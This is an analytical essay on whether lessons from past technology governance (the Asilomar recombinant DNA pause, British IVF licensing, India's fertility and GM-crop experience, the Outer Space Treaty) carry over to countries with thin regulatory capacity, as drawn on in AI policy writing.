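# Do lessons from past technology governance hold in countries with thin regulatory capacity?

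## The lessons usually drawn, and how to test them

Technology governance consists of the laws, agencies, treaties, technical standards and professional habits through which societies steer how a technology is made and used. Its modern history includes nuclear power, spaceflight, fertility treatment, genetic engineering, medicines and the internet. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy have looked to that history for models, and three substantial attempts appeared in 2024. Most of the models come from the United States and Britain, where governments with their own scientists, working courts and money to spend backed the arrangements these writers recommend.

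Most governments have much less regulatory capacity than those of the United States or Britain. They also tend to govern host states, where people use a product made elsewhere, rather than home states, where its maker is based. AI fits this pattern closely. Simon Chesterman's review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) cites a United Nations advisory body that examined the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. It found that the seven wealthy countries of the G7 were party to all of them, while more than a hundred countries were party to none. A lesson from the United States or Britain is useful to those countries only if it still works with much less regulatory capacity.

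### The lessons as their authors state them

Verity Harding gives the most hopeful version in *AI Needs You* (2024). She ran global policy at Google DeepMind and had earlier advised a British deputy prime minister. Harding rejects the common comparison between AI and the atomic bomb and proposes three other precedents instead.

Her first example is the space race, in which she says Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson balanced national defence against ideals of international cooperation, leading to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. She uses in vitro fertilization (IVF) to show the value of setting limits early. After the first IVF baby was born in England in 1978, Britain debated embryo research, reached a consensus, and then put licensing and a firm time limit into law. The early internet is her example of patient cooperation among engineers, companies and governments, above all in ICANN,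 the body that coordinates internet names and addresses. She concludes that political leaders can shape a technology if they choose to, and that ordinary citizens should help set its limits.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and finds the same three themes in all four.

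One theme is that governance depends on shared norms. In the early 1970s biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories everywhere respected the pause because researchers broadly agreed on the danger. Around 1979 the US National Security Agency won some agreement from academics that it had a legitimate interest in reviewing their encryption research. That agreement broke down over the next two decades as commercial demand for encryption grew and the government kept its export restrictions. Officials dismantled most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996.

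Vermeer's second theme is that states control physical things far better than they control knowledge. Nuclear non-proliferation works, to the extent it does, by monitoring fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Encryption, by contrast, is software and mathematics, and the people security agencies most wanted to keep it from got it anyway. He is therefore wary of any AI policy that depends on stopping the spread of software or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system).

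The remaining theme is partnership between government and the private sector, and the internet is his best case. American agencies paid for the research, bought the first networks and, in 1995, handed the backbone to private operators. Open technical bodies kept control of the standards.

Vermeer matches governance models to possible futures rather than recommending one. If dangerous AI needs scarce resources and trackable hardware, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might suit it. If the risks turn out to be minimal, light arrangements like the internet's would be enough. If dangerous AI becomes cheap to build, he would follow the example of genetic engineering, with trusted bodies forming norms among researchers. He ends with a warning borrowed from the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

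Other writers would regulate AI somewhat as rich countries regulate medicines, with a public authority examining each product before it can be sold. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, draws three lessons from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Regulators should judge whether a product works at the same time as whether it is safe, because they can't weigh its harms against benefits that nobody has measured. They should also force firms to produce information. Drug companies must give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, and the FDA does its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. The third lesson is that doctors, insurers and whistleblowers form a second line of defence when the official review has been too lax.

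The institute acknowledges that the comparison between drugs and AI is imperfect. A drug has an agreed end point, such as lower blood pressure, while the makers of general-purpose AI seldom make a claim specific enough to test. AI also has few equivalents of the doctor, who has a professional duty to the patient.

Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, examine British financial and climate regulation as well as medicines. Their six lessons include monitoring products after they go on sale, providing redress for people harmed, and not treating voluntary industry schemes as a substitute for public regulators with enforcement powers. Their first lesson, that a workable regime needs independent institutions with adequate resources and statutory backing, bears most on poorer states. The other five lessons depend on such institutions, which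 most countries lack. Even in Britain, they found, some sectors had monitored products rather poorly after sale, and better resourcing helped.

### Whose history this is

Chesterman's review objects that Harding "largely limits herself geographically to the United States and Britain" and starts, somewhat arbitrarily, at the Second World War. The "you" of her title is often explicitly the citizen of a Western democracy. He also doubts the precedents themselves, because private interests now drive space exploration, reproductive rights have become one of the most divisive subjects in American politics, and the openness of the internet helped surveillance tools spread. He would have preferred the limits on weapons of mass destruction, or public utilities such as water and the electricity grid, as examples.

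He also notices how much her stories depend on outstanding individuals: three presidents, Baroness Warnock and Margaret Thatcher for IVF, and Al Gore for the internet. His observation can be taken further. Thatcher's government had a civil service to draft and run a licensing system, and Gore's had a National Science Foundation that already operated a network. Leaders elsewhere may have had the will but lacked the institutions to carry it out. We can't tell from a history of only well-equipped states whether leadership or institutions made the difference.

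Much of the existing argument about analogies does not address this problem. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such works usually object that the technologies differ. AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private firms lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness, because it can supply concepts, show what will fail, and make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

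The reply is fair as far as it goes, but both it and the complaints it answers concern how closely one technology resembles another. A lesson that carries over from one technology to another could still fail in a state unlike the one it came from. Even if AI resembled drugs in every relevant way, a finance ministry with no money for reviewers would get little from the FDA's example.

Hatz records one criticism related to the gap between states, which is that proposals for a club of technologically advanced countries to control the supply of AI chips risk entrenching the existing hierarchy among states. Critics have long said the same of the nuclear regime.

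### Regulatory capacity as a set of jobs

Regulatory capacity is the staff, money, laboratories, legal powers and independence that a state needs to write rules, check compliance and punish breaches. The term is easier to apply to each of these tasks separately, because a government may do one well and another not at all.

Writing rules takes people who understand the technology and a forum that the affected parties trust. Vermeer names the National Academies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the American forums, and observes that in genetic engineering such bodies mostly gathered and clarified what researchers already thought. A country without a respected academy or a standards institute may find even this seemingly modest service hard to get.

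Then the state must learn what firms do. It needs a legal right to demand documents, inspectors to visit factories, a laboratory to test samples, and enough trained staff to read the material it receives. The FDA has this kind of power over information, which the AI Now Institute admires.

Deciding whether to allow a product is a separate job, and it depends more on independence than on equipment. An official has to be able to refuse a product against the wishes of the company, and sometimes of a minister, and the refusal has to stand. Davies and Smakman report that regulators do worse on safety when the law also tells them to promote innovation or competitiveness, so even well-funded agencies can lose some of this ability to refuse.

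Punishment comes after a violation and cannot make up for failures in the earlier jobs. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from gene-edited embryos. He had broken the rules of China's health and science ministries and received a three-year prison sentence. Vermeer still classes the episode as a failure of governance, because other researchers knew of the work and did not stop it.

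The last job, keeping promises, is easy to overlook because it often means not intervening. The engineers who run internet standards once refused an American government request to change their protocols to give officials lawful access to communications. The government left the standards alone and sought leverage over cables and equipment instead. Private governance of the internet depended on that restraint. A telephone company deciding whether to invest in a country similarly needs assurance that the next government will not rewrite its licence.

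Thin regulatory capacity, then, is the lack of one or more of these resources for a given task, which has to be specified. Chesterman notes that government lawyers have been hopelessly outmatched when they have tried to apply existing law to the large technology companies, and he suspects that the line between public and private power now matters more than the line between North and South. On that view, every state has thin capacity when it faces the largest firms. This is a useful corrective, but an American agency outspent by a technology company still has courts, subpoenas and the company's headquarters within its reach, and a host state may have none of these.

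### How the World Health Organization measures it

Medicines regulation has the best measure of regulatory capacity. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades national medicines regulators with a tool described in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool* (Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues, 2020). The tool covers the national system as a whole and eight functions: approving products, tracking side effects, watching the market, licensing businesses, inspecting them, laboratory testing, overseeing clinical trials, and releasing batches of products such as vaccines. Assessors mark 268 items across these areas on a four-step scale from not implemented to fully implemented.

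The result is a maturity level from 1 to 4. At level 1, some elements of a regulatory system exist. At level 2, the system is still evolving and performs its essential functions only in part. At level 3, it is stable, well-functioning and integrated, which WHO treats as the minimum target for most countries. Level 4 adds advanced performance and continuous improvement. The weakest function sets the overall level, so a regulator at level 3 in everything except inspection, where it is at level 2, is rated level 2.

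Among the five jobs, the tool focuses heavily on learning. Half of its eight functions are ways of finding things out: monitoring side effects, market surveillance, inspection and laboratory work. Neither punishment nor keeping promises to investors has its own function.

Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues also reported that 99 of WHO's 194 member states were at level 1, 45 at level 2 and 50 at level 3 or 4, so about three-quarters fell short of the target. Only 26 countries had completed a formal assessment by the end of 2019, and WHO estimated the grades of many others from older assessments or from their standing as trusted authorities. Most of the African regulators at level 3 in WHO's *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs)* (2026), dated 24 August 2026, earned that grade after the 2020 paper.

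African regulators have made the clearest progress on WHO's maturity scale. WHO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy on regulation* (2025) puts the number of level 3 regulators in its African Region at two in 2018. That figure is doubtful, because Khadem Broojerdi and colleagues describe Tanzania, which reached level 3 only in December 2018, as the first African country confirmed at that level. The later dates are more certain. Egypt and Nigeria joined Ghana and Tanzania in March 2022, according to CGTN's *Egypt, Nigeria medicines regulators achieve WHO maturity level 3 statuses* (2022), and South Africa followed later that year. By July 2025 WHO counted seven in its African Region, which does not include Egypt. Ethiopia qualified later in 2025. In August 2026 Mozambique became the tenth on the continent, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of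 medicines and imported vaccines*, after Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. Kenya's regulator was aiming to reach level 3 in December 2026, according to Beja, in *Kenya in a drive to attain WHO medicine production level*.

The number rose from two, or perhaps one, to ten in under eight years, which is fast for institutions of this sort. The rest of the region has barely moved up the scale. As of July 2025, 37 of the 47 countries in WHO's African Region were at level 1, and only Ethiopia was at level 2. WHO had formally assessed just 15 of the 47, so most of the low grades are self-assessments.

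The same progress report shows how much a single grade hides. While 46 of the 47 countries can assess the quality of a medical product when a company applies to sell it, only 25 regularly check all the medical products already on the market.

The grades also cover particular products. South Africa's level 3 is for vaccines, and its regulator had to earn it again in 2026 (SAHPRA, 2026). WHO's interim list of trusted authorities has Tanzania at level 3 for medicines and Viet Nam at level 3 for vaccines. Strength in regulating medicines is also weak evidence of strength in regulating telephones or data. The UN's International Telecommunication Union scores digital regulation separately in 193 countries, and Argaam's *KSA ranks 2nd globally in Digital Regulatory Maturity Index 2025* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia ranks second, just behind Germany.

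### The test and its limits

Breaking capacity into jobs lets us test a lesson against evidence. We name the job that a capable state did in the precedent, then look for cases, mostly in Africa, South Asia and Latin America, where the domestic regulator did not do it. Next, we check what happened and whether a substitute, meaning another body such as a court, a foreign regulator or a buyer, did the job instead. A lesson transfers if the arrangement it recommends gives a similar result where the domestic regulator has thin capacity.

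Vermeer's advice on partnership, for example, draws on American precedents in which public bodies brought scientists and companies together and turned their views into guidance, and both sides trusted them. It can be tested against partnerships in countries that had no such body. If companies there kept to sensible norms anyway, the trusted convener mattered less than Vermeer believes. If a regional academy or a UN agency convened the partnership instead, the lesson transfers on condition that the outsider stays. If the companies wrote the rules to suit themselves, the lesson does not transfer.

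The condition that the substitute stays is important because substitutes have their own budgets and interests. WHO's prequalification programme vets medical products for countries without a robust regulator. The department responsible lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 after steep cuts in foreign aid, according to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). Joint assessments of medicines by groups of African countries have been irregular because they depend on donor money.

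This test relies on a small number of cases that were not chosen at random. Disasters leave inquiries and court records, while a success in a small ministry may leave nothing, so the record probably makes states with thin regulatory capacity look worse than they are. The famous precedents have the opposite bias, because they became famous by working. Vermeer's encryption history helps correct for this by describing a failure in a well-resourced state. One of the best-resourced security agencies in the world spent about two decades on a policy that damaged American software firms, weakened security at home and did not keep strong encryption from determined users. Capacity does not guarantee a good result, so a failure in Dhaka or Lima counts against a lesson only if the same arrangement did better in a richer capital.

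Income and politics also make these lessons hard to test. A country with few inspectors usually also has few doctors, overloaded courts and a press with little money for investigations, so when a rule fails there, the missing inspectors may not be the reason. The FDA's second line of defence, for example, depends on insurers and specialists, and a poor country is likely to be short of them as well as of reviewers. A government may also underfund a regulator on purpose to protect a friendly company, in which case thin capacity is a result of politics rather than a separate cause. The best available remedy is to compare countries of similar income with stronger and weaker regulators, or one country before and after it built up an agency. Africa's level 3 group makes such comparisons possible because it includes Ethiopia, Mozambique and Rwanda, which reached that level despite being poor.

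Regulatory capacity also varies across the "Global South". Indonesia is among the 38 countries with a WHO Listed Authority, a regulator whose decisions WHO considers fit for others to rely on, and it joined in the same year as Japan and the United Kingdom. Capacity is uneven even within one field and one region. Kenya, which had not reached maturity level 3 by mid-2026, has two quality control laboratories that meet WHO's prequalification standard. Rwanda and Senegal have reached level 3, but neither has any of the ten such laboratories that WHO named for its African Region in 2025.

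## Voluntary restraint and licensing in biotechnology

Two of the precedents in the previous section come from biotechnology: Vermeer's pause on DNA experiments and Harding's British limit on embryo research. In both cases, a group of scientists or a committee agreed on a limit and everyone else kept to it. These agreements are harder to copy than they look, because each relied on a public body with the power to enforce it. The American body could take away a researcher's grant, and the British one could take away a clinic's licence. India had a large fertility industry for years without such licensing, and farmers in India and Brazil planted genetically modified crops without permission. These cases give some idea of how well a norm or rule works when no public body can withdraw a grant or licence.

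### From a pause to a condition of funding

In the United States, voluntary restraint began with one planned experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join genes from bacteria to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that the hybrid might end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues, who grew more worried as the technique developed. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

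Researchers did hold off, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA work. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most work could resume if the containment matched the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench up to air locks, showers and filtered exhaust. At the higher levels, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Some experiments, such as cloning genes for toxins, had to wait.

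The Asilomar statement had no legal force, and its writers could only urge scientists to follow it until national bodies wrote codes of practice. A day after the meeting closed, a new advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Full NIH guidelines followed in 1976.

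Fredrickson's account also makes the restraint look less spontaneous than it does in summaries. On the last evening, a law professor explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists and raised the possibility that the Secretary of Labor might write their rules. According to Fredrickson, this strengthened their resolve to unite and show that they could finish the job themselves. The next morning, only four or five people, including James Watson, voted against the statement. Self-regulation was attractive partly because the state was clearly able to regulate the scientists if they did not regulate themselves.

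The current grant terms in NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* require a university that takes NIH money for this kind of research to apply the guidelines to all such projects, including those NIH does not fund, and to keep a standing biosafety committee to review experiments. After a breach, NIH can suspend or end awards across the organisation, so a university has good reason to police its own staff.

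In the summer of 1980, Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used recombinant genes in patients in Israel and Italy without approval from UCLA or NIH. UCLA's committee had been considering an earlier proposal of his for a year, and it later refused permission because it wanted more experiments in mice. NIH withheld $162,283 of continued funding from one of his grants and attached conditions to the rest. Cline appealed to the health department's Grant Appeals Board, which upheld the penalty (GAB 1982).

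The case is also an early example of a host state depending on a home state. The Israeli review committee had approved a plan that involved no recombinant genes, and had asked UCLA and NIH whether the work fell under the American guidelines. After returning home, Cline telephoned the Israeli doctors to tell them he had used recombinant genes. In Italy he had obtained only the spoken consent of one division head. The penalty for his work in both countries came from the US government.

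Enforcing research rules by threatening to withdraw funding works only if researchers depend on the funder. American companies without federal grants could choose whether to follow the NIH guidelines, and a government that spends little on research has little funding to withdraw. Such governments also had little part in writing the rules. Fredrickson's list of participants at Asilomar includes scientists from Poland, Japan, Israel and the Soviet Union, but nobody from an institution in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

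Foreign funders can fill some of this gap. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced a ban on federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful, and new restrictions on work outside the United States. For some foreign projects, agencies must now decide whether the institution meets American standards and can supervise the work, as the law firm Butler Snow explains in *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*. American officials then do work that a local biosafety regulator would otherwise do, but only for projects that seek American money. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) also proposed a broader biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar.

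### Britain's licence

Britain chose licensing because fertility treatment takes place in clinics, many of which need no research grant. The *Warnock Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), produced by a government inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock, proposed an authority independent of government, with a lay chairman and its own inspectors. The authority would license every clinic and, separately, every research project on human embryos. Researchers would have to state in advance how many embryos they would use and for how many days, and keep records that inspectors could see. Research on an embryo more than fourteen days after fertilisation would be a crime.

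Harding's account stresses the consensus Britain reached, but the committee itself was divided on embryo research. Three members wanted to forbid it, and four others objected to creating embryos for the purpose. The members did agree on the need for a licensing body. "None of our other recommendations can have any practical impact," they wrote, until it existed. They did not try to estimate its cost, which is easier to leave out in a country that can be expected to pay.

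Parliament took six years to act. In the meantime, in March 1985, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority (AIM25). It approved clinics and research projects without any statutory basis, and a minister told Parliament that it had cost only £82,000 in its first year (Hansard 1986). As late as January 1990, the government confirmed that no legislation controlled IVF (Hansard 1990). Britain therefore relied for several years on a system close to the one India later tried.

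The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* replaced voluntary restraint with compulsory licensing. Nobody may create, keep or use an embryo without a licence, and no licence can permit anyone to keep one after the primitive streak appears. The streak is a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, and the Act treats it as present by the fourteenth day at the latest. The limit is simple to enforce because inspectors can check the dates in a laboratory's records and need not judge the ethics of the experiment.

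The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has run the licensing system since 1991. It inspects licensed centres every two years, according to HFEA's *Business plan 2026–2027*, and clinics must renew their licences, which usually last up to four years. The number of IVF patients has grown from about 6,000 in 1991 to more than 52,000 in 2023. In 2024/25, clinics reported incidents in under one per cent of more than 100,000 treatment, storage or donation cycles.

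Those figures come from HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing in which the regulator mostly objects to the limits of its powers. It can suspend or remove a licence but cannot fine anyone, and closing a clinic harms patients who are in the middle of treatment. It also cannot regulate online companies that arrange fertility care without doing the licensed procedures themselves. Patients now pay privately for 73 per cent of treatment, and many clinics belong to commercial groups, so Britain has begun to face, on a smaller scale, the kind of market that India had from the start. The Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the regulator has asked the government to extend the fourteen-day limit to 28 days. Parliament would have to agree, because the limit is in the statute.

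### India's fertility industry without a licence

In 2005 the Indian Council of Medical Research, the government's medical research body, issued national guidelines for fertility clinics. They covered consent, record-keeping, donor screening and the treatment of surrogate mothers, and allowed payment for surrogacy. Clinics had no legal duty to follow them, or even to register. A bill drafted in 2008 would have made such rules binding, but it and several successors lapsed or stalled.

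The industry grew quickly while clinics were unlicensed. In 2009 the Law Commission of India, which advises the government on legislation, valued it at 25,000 crore rupees, or about five billion US dollars at the time. Other estimates were less than half of that. Nobody could settle the matter because, without licensing, the regulator did not know how many clinics there were.

The best-documented harms are individual cases that reached a court or a newspaper. In 2010 a 17-year-old girl died in Mumbai shortly after a clinic collected her eggs, although the guidelines set a minimum age of 18 for donors. A surrogate mother died in Ahmedabad in 2012. In 2008 a baby girl born to a surrogate in Gujarat was left with uncertain legal status because the Japanese couple who had commissioned her divorced before the birth, and the case went to India's Supreme Court. Twins born to a surrogate the same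 year for a German couple waited about two years to leave India because Germany did not recognise the arrangement. No one knows how often clinics injured or cheated women who never went to court, partly because of the missing register.

Britain's voluntary authority is the obvious comparison for India, since in both countries a medical research council tried to govern clinics by professional agreement. Britain had few clinics, many of them in public hospitals or run by doctors who cared about their standing with the Royal College, and everyone expected a statute to follow. India had a large private market with foreign customers and went years without a statute. India's surrogates were also much poorer than their clients, which licensing would not have changed, so inspection capacity alone does not explain the difference.

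The Indian government closed its surrogacy market to foreigners without passing a new Act. From 2012 it restricted medical visas for surrogacy to married couples, and in 2015 it barred foreigners from commissioning surrogate births in India. The government could enforce these limits by refusing visas, even though it could not inspect thousands of clinics. Much of the international trade moved to other countries.

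India's Parliament finally passed two Acts in December 2021, which took effect in January 2022. One requires fertility clinics and egg and sperm banks to register, and creates national and state boards and a central registry. The other bans paid surrogacy, with prison terms of up to ten years, and limits unpaid surrogacy mainly to married Indian couples with a medical need. On paper, India now has what the Warnock Committee recommended, with harsher penalties.

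Enforcement since then has been uneven. In July 2025 police in Hyderabad arrested the head of a fertility centre after a couple who had paid for a surrogate birth learned from a DNA test that the baby was not theirs. Investigators said that the centre had bought the baby from poor parents and had kept operating after its licence lapsed. A lapsed licence should be the easiest breach for a regulator to spot, but it was the couple's test that exposed the centre. Much of the other activity has been in the Supreme Court, where couples have challenged the eligibility rules. In October 2025 the court held that the Act's age limits do not apply to couples who had frozen embryos before it took effect. The court has made the law fairer to people trying to comply with it, but it can't inspect clinics.

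### Seed that farmers can copy

The Asilomar system relied on a fairly small profession whose members knew one another and mostly drew on the same funders. Genetically modified crops took recombinant DNA out of the laboratory and into the hands of seed dealers and soybean farmers, who do not belong to that profession and have no grants to lose. Governments therefore added licensing, which requires a company to get approval before it sells a modified crop.

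In India, a national committee, then called the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, decided whether to approve genetically modified crops. In 2001 it was still considering an application from Mahyco, the Indian partner of the American company Monsanto, for Bt cotton, which contains a bacterial gene that makes it toxic to bollworms. Bollworms badly damaged cotton in Gujarat that year, but fields of one hybrid, Navbharat 151, were almost undamaged. Tests found the Bt gene in it. A local company had been selling the hybrid as ordinary cotton, and farmers had planted thousands of hectares.

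The committee ordered the crop destroyed, but the state government faced angry farmers with a good harvest in their fields and largely did not enforce the order. In March 2002, about five months after the discovery, the committee approved Mahyco's hybrids. For several seasons afterwards, cheaper unapproved Bt seed competed with the legal kind in Gujarat and, by most estimates, covered more land there. The unapproved seed lost ground after the authorities approved many more hybrids and state governments forced down the price of legal seed in 2006. The lower price of legal seed probably contributed more to this decline than raids on dealers did.

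In 1996 Argentina approved Monsanto's genetically modified soy, which tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. Brazil's biosafety commission cleared it in 1998, but a consumer group and Greenpeace won a court order blocking it until an environmental study was done. Farmers in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul brought in seed from Argentina anyway. By 2003 the modified soy made up most of the state's soy harvest, and the federal government, unwilling to ruin the growers, issued a temporary decree allowing them to sell it. Similar decrees covered the next plantings until a 2005 biosafety law replaced them with permanent rules.

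Both governments gave way because farmers could multiply the seed so quickly. A soybean plant mostly pollinates itself, so its seeds carry the same trait and a farmer can replant them. If a farmer sows 60 kilograms on a hectare, harvests 2,400 and keeps it all for seed, it will plant 40 hectares the next year and 1,600 the year after that. A licence works by controlling a seller, but after two seasons farmers no longer need one. The regulator then has to act against thousands of farmers who have already planted their crops and who can vote.

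Cotton is a little harder to copy. Most Indian farmers grow hybrids, whose saved seed produces less vigorous plants, and about a quarter of those plants lack the Bt gene if only one parent carried it. But small seed companies that got hold of the Bt parent line could make fresh hybrids by hand, and many did.

The United States had a similar failure in 2000, when campaigners found traces of StarLink, a modified maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Its maker gave up the registration and helped pay to buy back the crop, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. American officials had a solvent company to deal with and grain handlers who could test deliveries. Maize was also easier to control, because American farmers buy new hybrid seed every year. Some of the difference in outcome between Gujarat and the American Midwest therefore comes from biology rather than regulatory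 capacity.

No one has shown that the unapproved cotton or soy harmed people who ate products made from them. The loss of control did clearer harm to pest management. Indian growers of approved Bt cotton were supposed to plant a strip of ordinary cotton beside it to slow the evolution of resistant insects. Few did, and growers of unapproved seed had no such instructions. In 2010 Monsanto confirmed that pink bollworms in Gujarat had become resistant to the original gene. Legal growers broke the rule too, so unapproved seed can't be the whole explanation, but a regulator that did not know who was growing what had little hope of enforcing the rule on anyone.

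### The gene-edited babies

Voluntary restraint also failed in China, a powerful state, which might suggest that such failures have little to do with thin regulatory capacity. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, created the gene-edited babies born in 2018. Other scientists had been publicly calling for a moratorium on such births since 2015, so the norm was not obscure.

China has a formidable police force, but its supervision of embryo research was too thin to stop He Jiankui. Official investigators found that he had raised his own money, so no funder had control over him. They also found that he had forged an ethics approval and sent other people to take blood tests in place of the prospective fathers, whose HIV infection would have barred them from fertility treatment. The 2003 ministry rules against editing embryos for reproduction carried no criminal penalties of their own, and the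 court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China added a specific offence to its criminal code only in a reform that took effect in 2021.

That answer is incomplete. A liar can also get past a well-staffed regulator, and Cline misled an Israeli committee while working for a university under close NIH supervision. Grant conditions and licences do not reliably stop one determined person, but they make detection more likely and give colleagues a reason to speak up, which mattered in Shenzhen because some of He's colleagues knew. The professional consensus was also weaker afterwards. Vermeer notes that when scientists called for a new moratorium in 2019, many leading researchers thought it unnecessary and unhelpful, and that neither the American academies nor the WHO strictly recommended one.

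### Regulators that caught up

Brazil's 2005 law rebuilt its biosafety commission, CTNBio, with 27 members who hold doctorates and whose safety decisions bind other agencies. A council of ministers can still rule on wider national interests. The law settled a dispute between the commission and the courts that had left farmers with no legal way to grow a popular crop. Brazil now plants more modified crops than any country except the United States, and nearly all of its soy comes from approved varieties.

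Private firms solved another part of the problem. Monsanto could not watch every farm, so from about 2003 it arranged for grain buyers in southern Brazil to test soy on delivery and collect a royalty on any that carried its gene. This was easier than tracking millions of bags of seed because the harvest passes through far fewer warehouses. But the buyers were collecting payment for Monsanto and had no reason to check safety. There is also little evidence that CTNBio, the national biosafety commission, could turn down a company. It has approved well over a hundred products and very rarely refused one, which is good evidence that it can reach decisions that hold.

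In 2019, Nigeria's National Biosafety Management Agency, created by a 2015 law, approved a cowpea modified to resist the pod borer, a caterpillar that can destroy most of a crop. The approval came before farmers were growing the modified cowpea, and they could buy the seed from 2021. Farmers can save and replant cowpea seed as easily as soy, but they had no reason to hide the practice. The developers, a Nigerian public research institute and a non-profit foundation, had the gene free of royalties, so saving seed deprived nobody of income. Foreign donors paid for much of the development and safety testing, so the agency was assessing a product whose backers wanted it to succeed as a model.

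Kenya's National Biosafety Authority had trained staff and a legal mandate under a 2009 law, but ministers could still override its decisions. In 2012 the cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food after a French study of rats, which the journal retracted the following year. The ban lasted until 2022, and court cases over its removal have continued since.

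## Treaties that rely on national supervision: outer space

Grant conditions and clinic licences work inside one country, but spaceflight needed wider rules because a satellite's owner, launch site and customers may all be in different countries. The main answer was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Harding presents as a product of good presidential leadership. Its drafters left each government to supervise its own companies and created no international inspectorate, so the treaty works only as well as the domestic office responsible for supervision.

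### From the treaty to a company

Only states can join the Outer Space Treaty. Article VI makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Under Article VII, a state is liable for damage an object causes if it launched the object, procured its launch, or provided the territory or facility for the launch, so several states can be liable for the same rocket.

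Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if nobody was at fault, but it is liable for damage to another spacecraft only if there was fault. The convention sets no upper limit on compensation.

Suppose a private rocket launched from Florida falls on a town abroad. The injured country claims compensation from the United States government, which pays and then recovers what it can from the company under American law. A careful government therefore requires the company to get a licence and insurance, and checks the rocket before launch. The treaty provides no money for the office that does this work and no penalty for a state without one.

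The United States divides supervision of space activities among several agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth. The country has no single space act or space regulator, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulating Outer Space* (2023) points out.

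Licensing a launch takes considerable expertise. A licensed company must reimburse the government for foreign claims up to the lowest of three figures: the maximum probable loss, the most insurance available at a reasonable price, and $500 million. According to *Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?* (von der Dunk, 2012), the highest figure in any licence appeared to be $261 million, for a Delta 4 rocket. To estimate the maximum probable loss, the government needs people who can work out where the pieces of a failed rocket would land and whom they would hit.

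Even the United States cannot always stop a launch it has refused. In 2017 the FCC turned down Swarm Technologies, a Californian company, because its satellites might be too small to track. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket in January 2018. The FCC could still punish a company on American soil, and Swarm agreed to pay $900,000. As with Cline's experiments in Israel and Italy, the home state acted afterward, and the state where the work took place had not stopped it.

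Few governments had built anything comparable. Von der Dunk found only a dozen or so national laws on private space activity in 2012, and their scope varied. Britain licensed its own nationals wherever they operated, while Brazil licensed only launches from Brazilian territory. The treaty does not define "national activities", so a company could be covered by neither of two such laws. More states have since set up licensing bodies, which Dempsey, in *National Laws Governing Commercial Space Activities*, attributes partly to their treaty obligations and partly to the wish to protect their treasuries.

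### The equatorial states' claim

Article I promises that the use of space will benefit all countries, whatever their level of development. Countries without rockets soon had reason to doubt this. The most valuable place for a communications satellite was the geostationary orbit, a ring 35,786 kilometres above the equator where a satellite stays above the same spot on Earth. Satellites there must be spaced apart to avoid radio interference, and a spacing of two degrees leaves 180 positions. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, mostly gave states positions in the order they requested them.

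In December 1976 eight equatorial countries, including Colombia, Kenya and Indonesia, issued the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territories. They argued that the orbit exists because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids any state to appropriate outer space, but the treaty does not say where outer space begins, and the eight countries held that the ban did not apply to the orbit.

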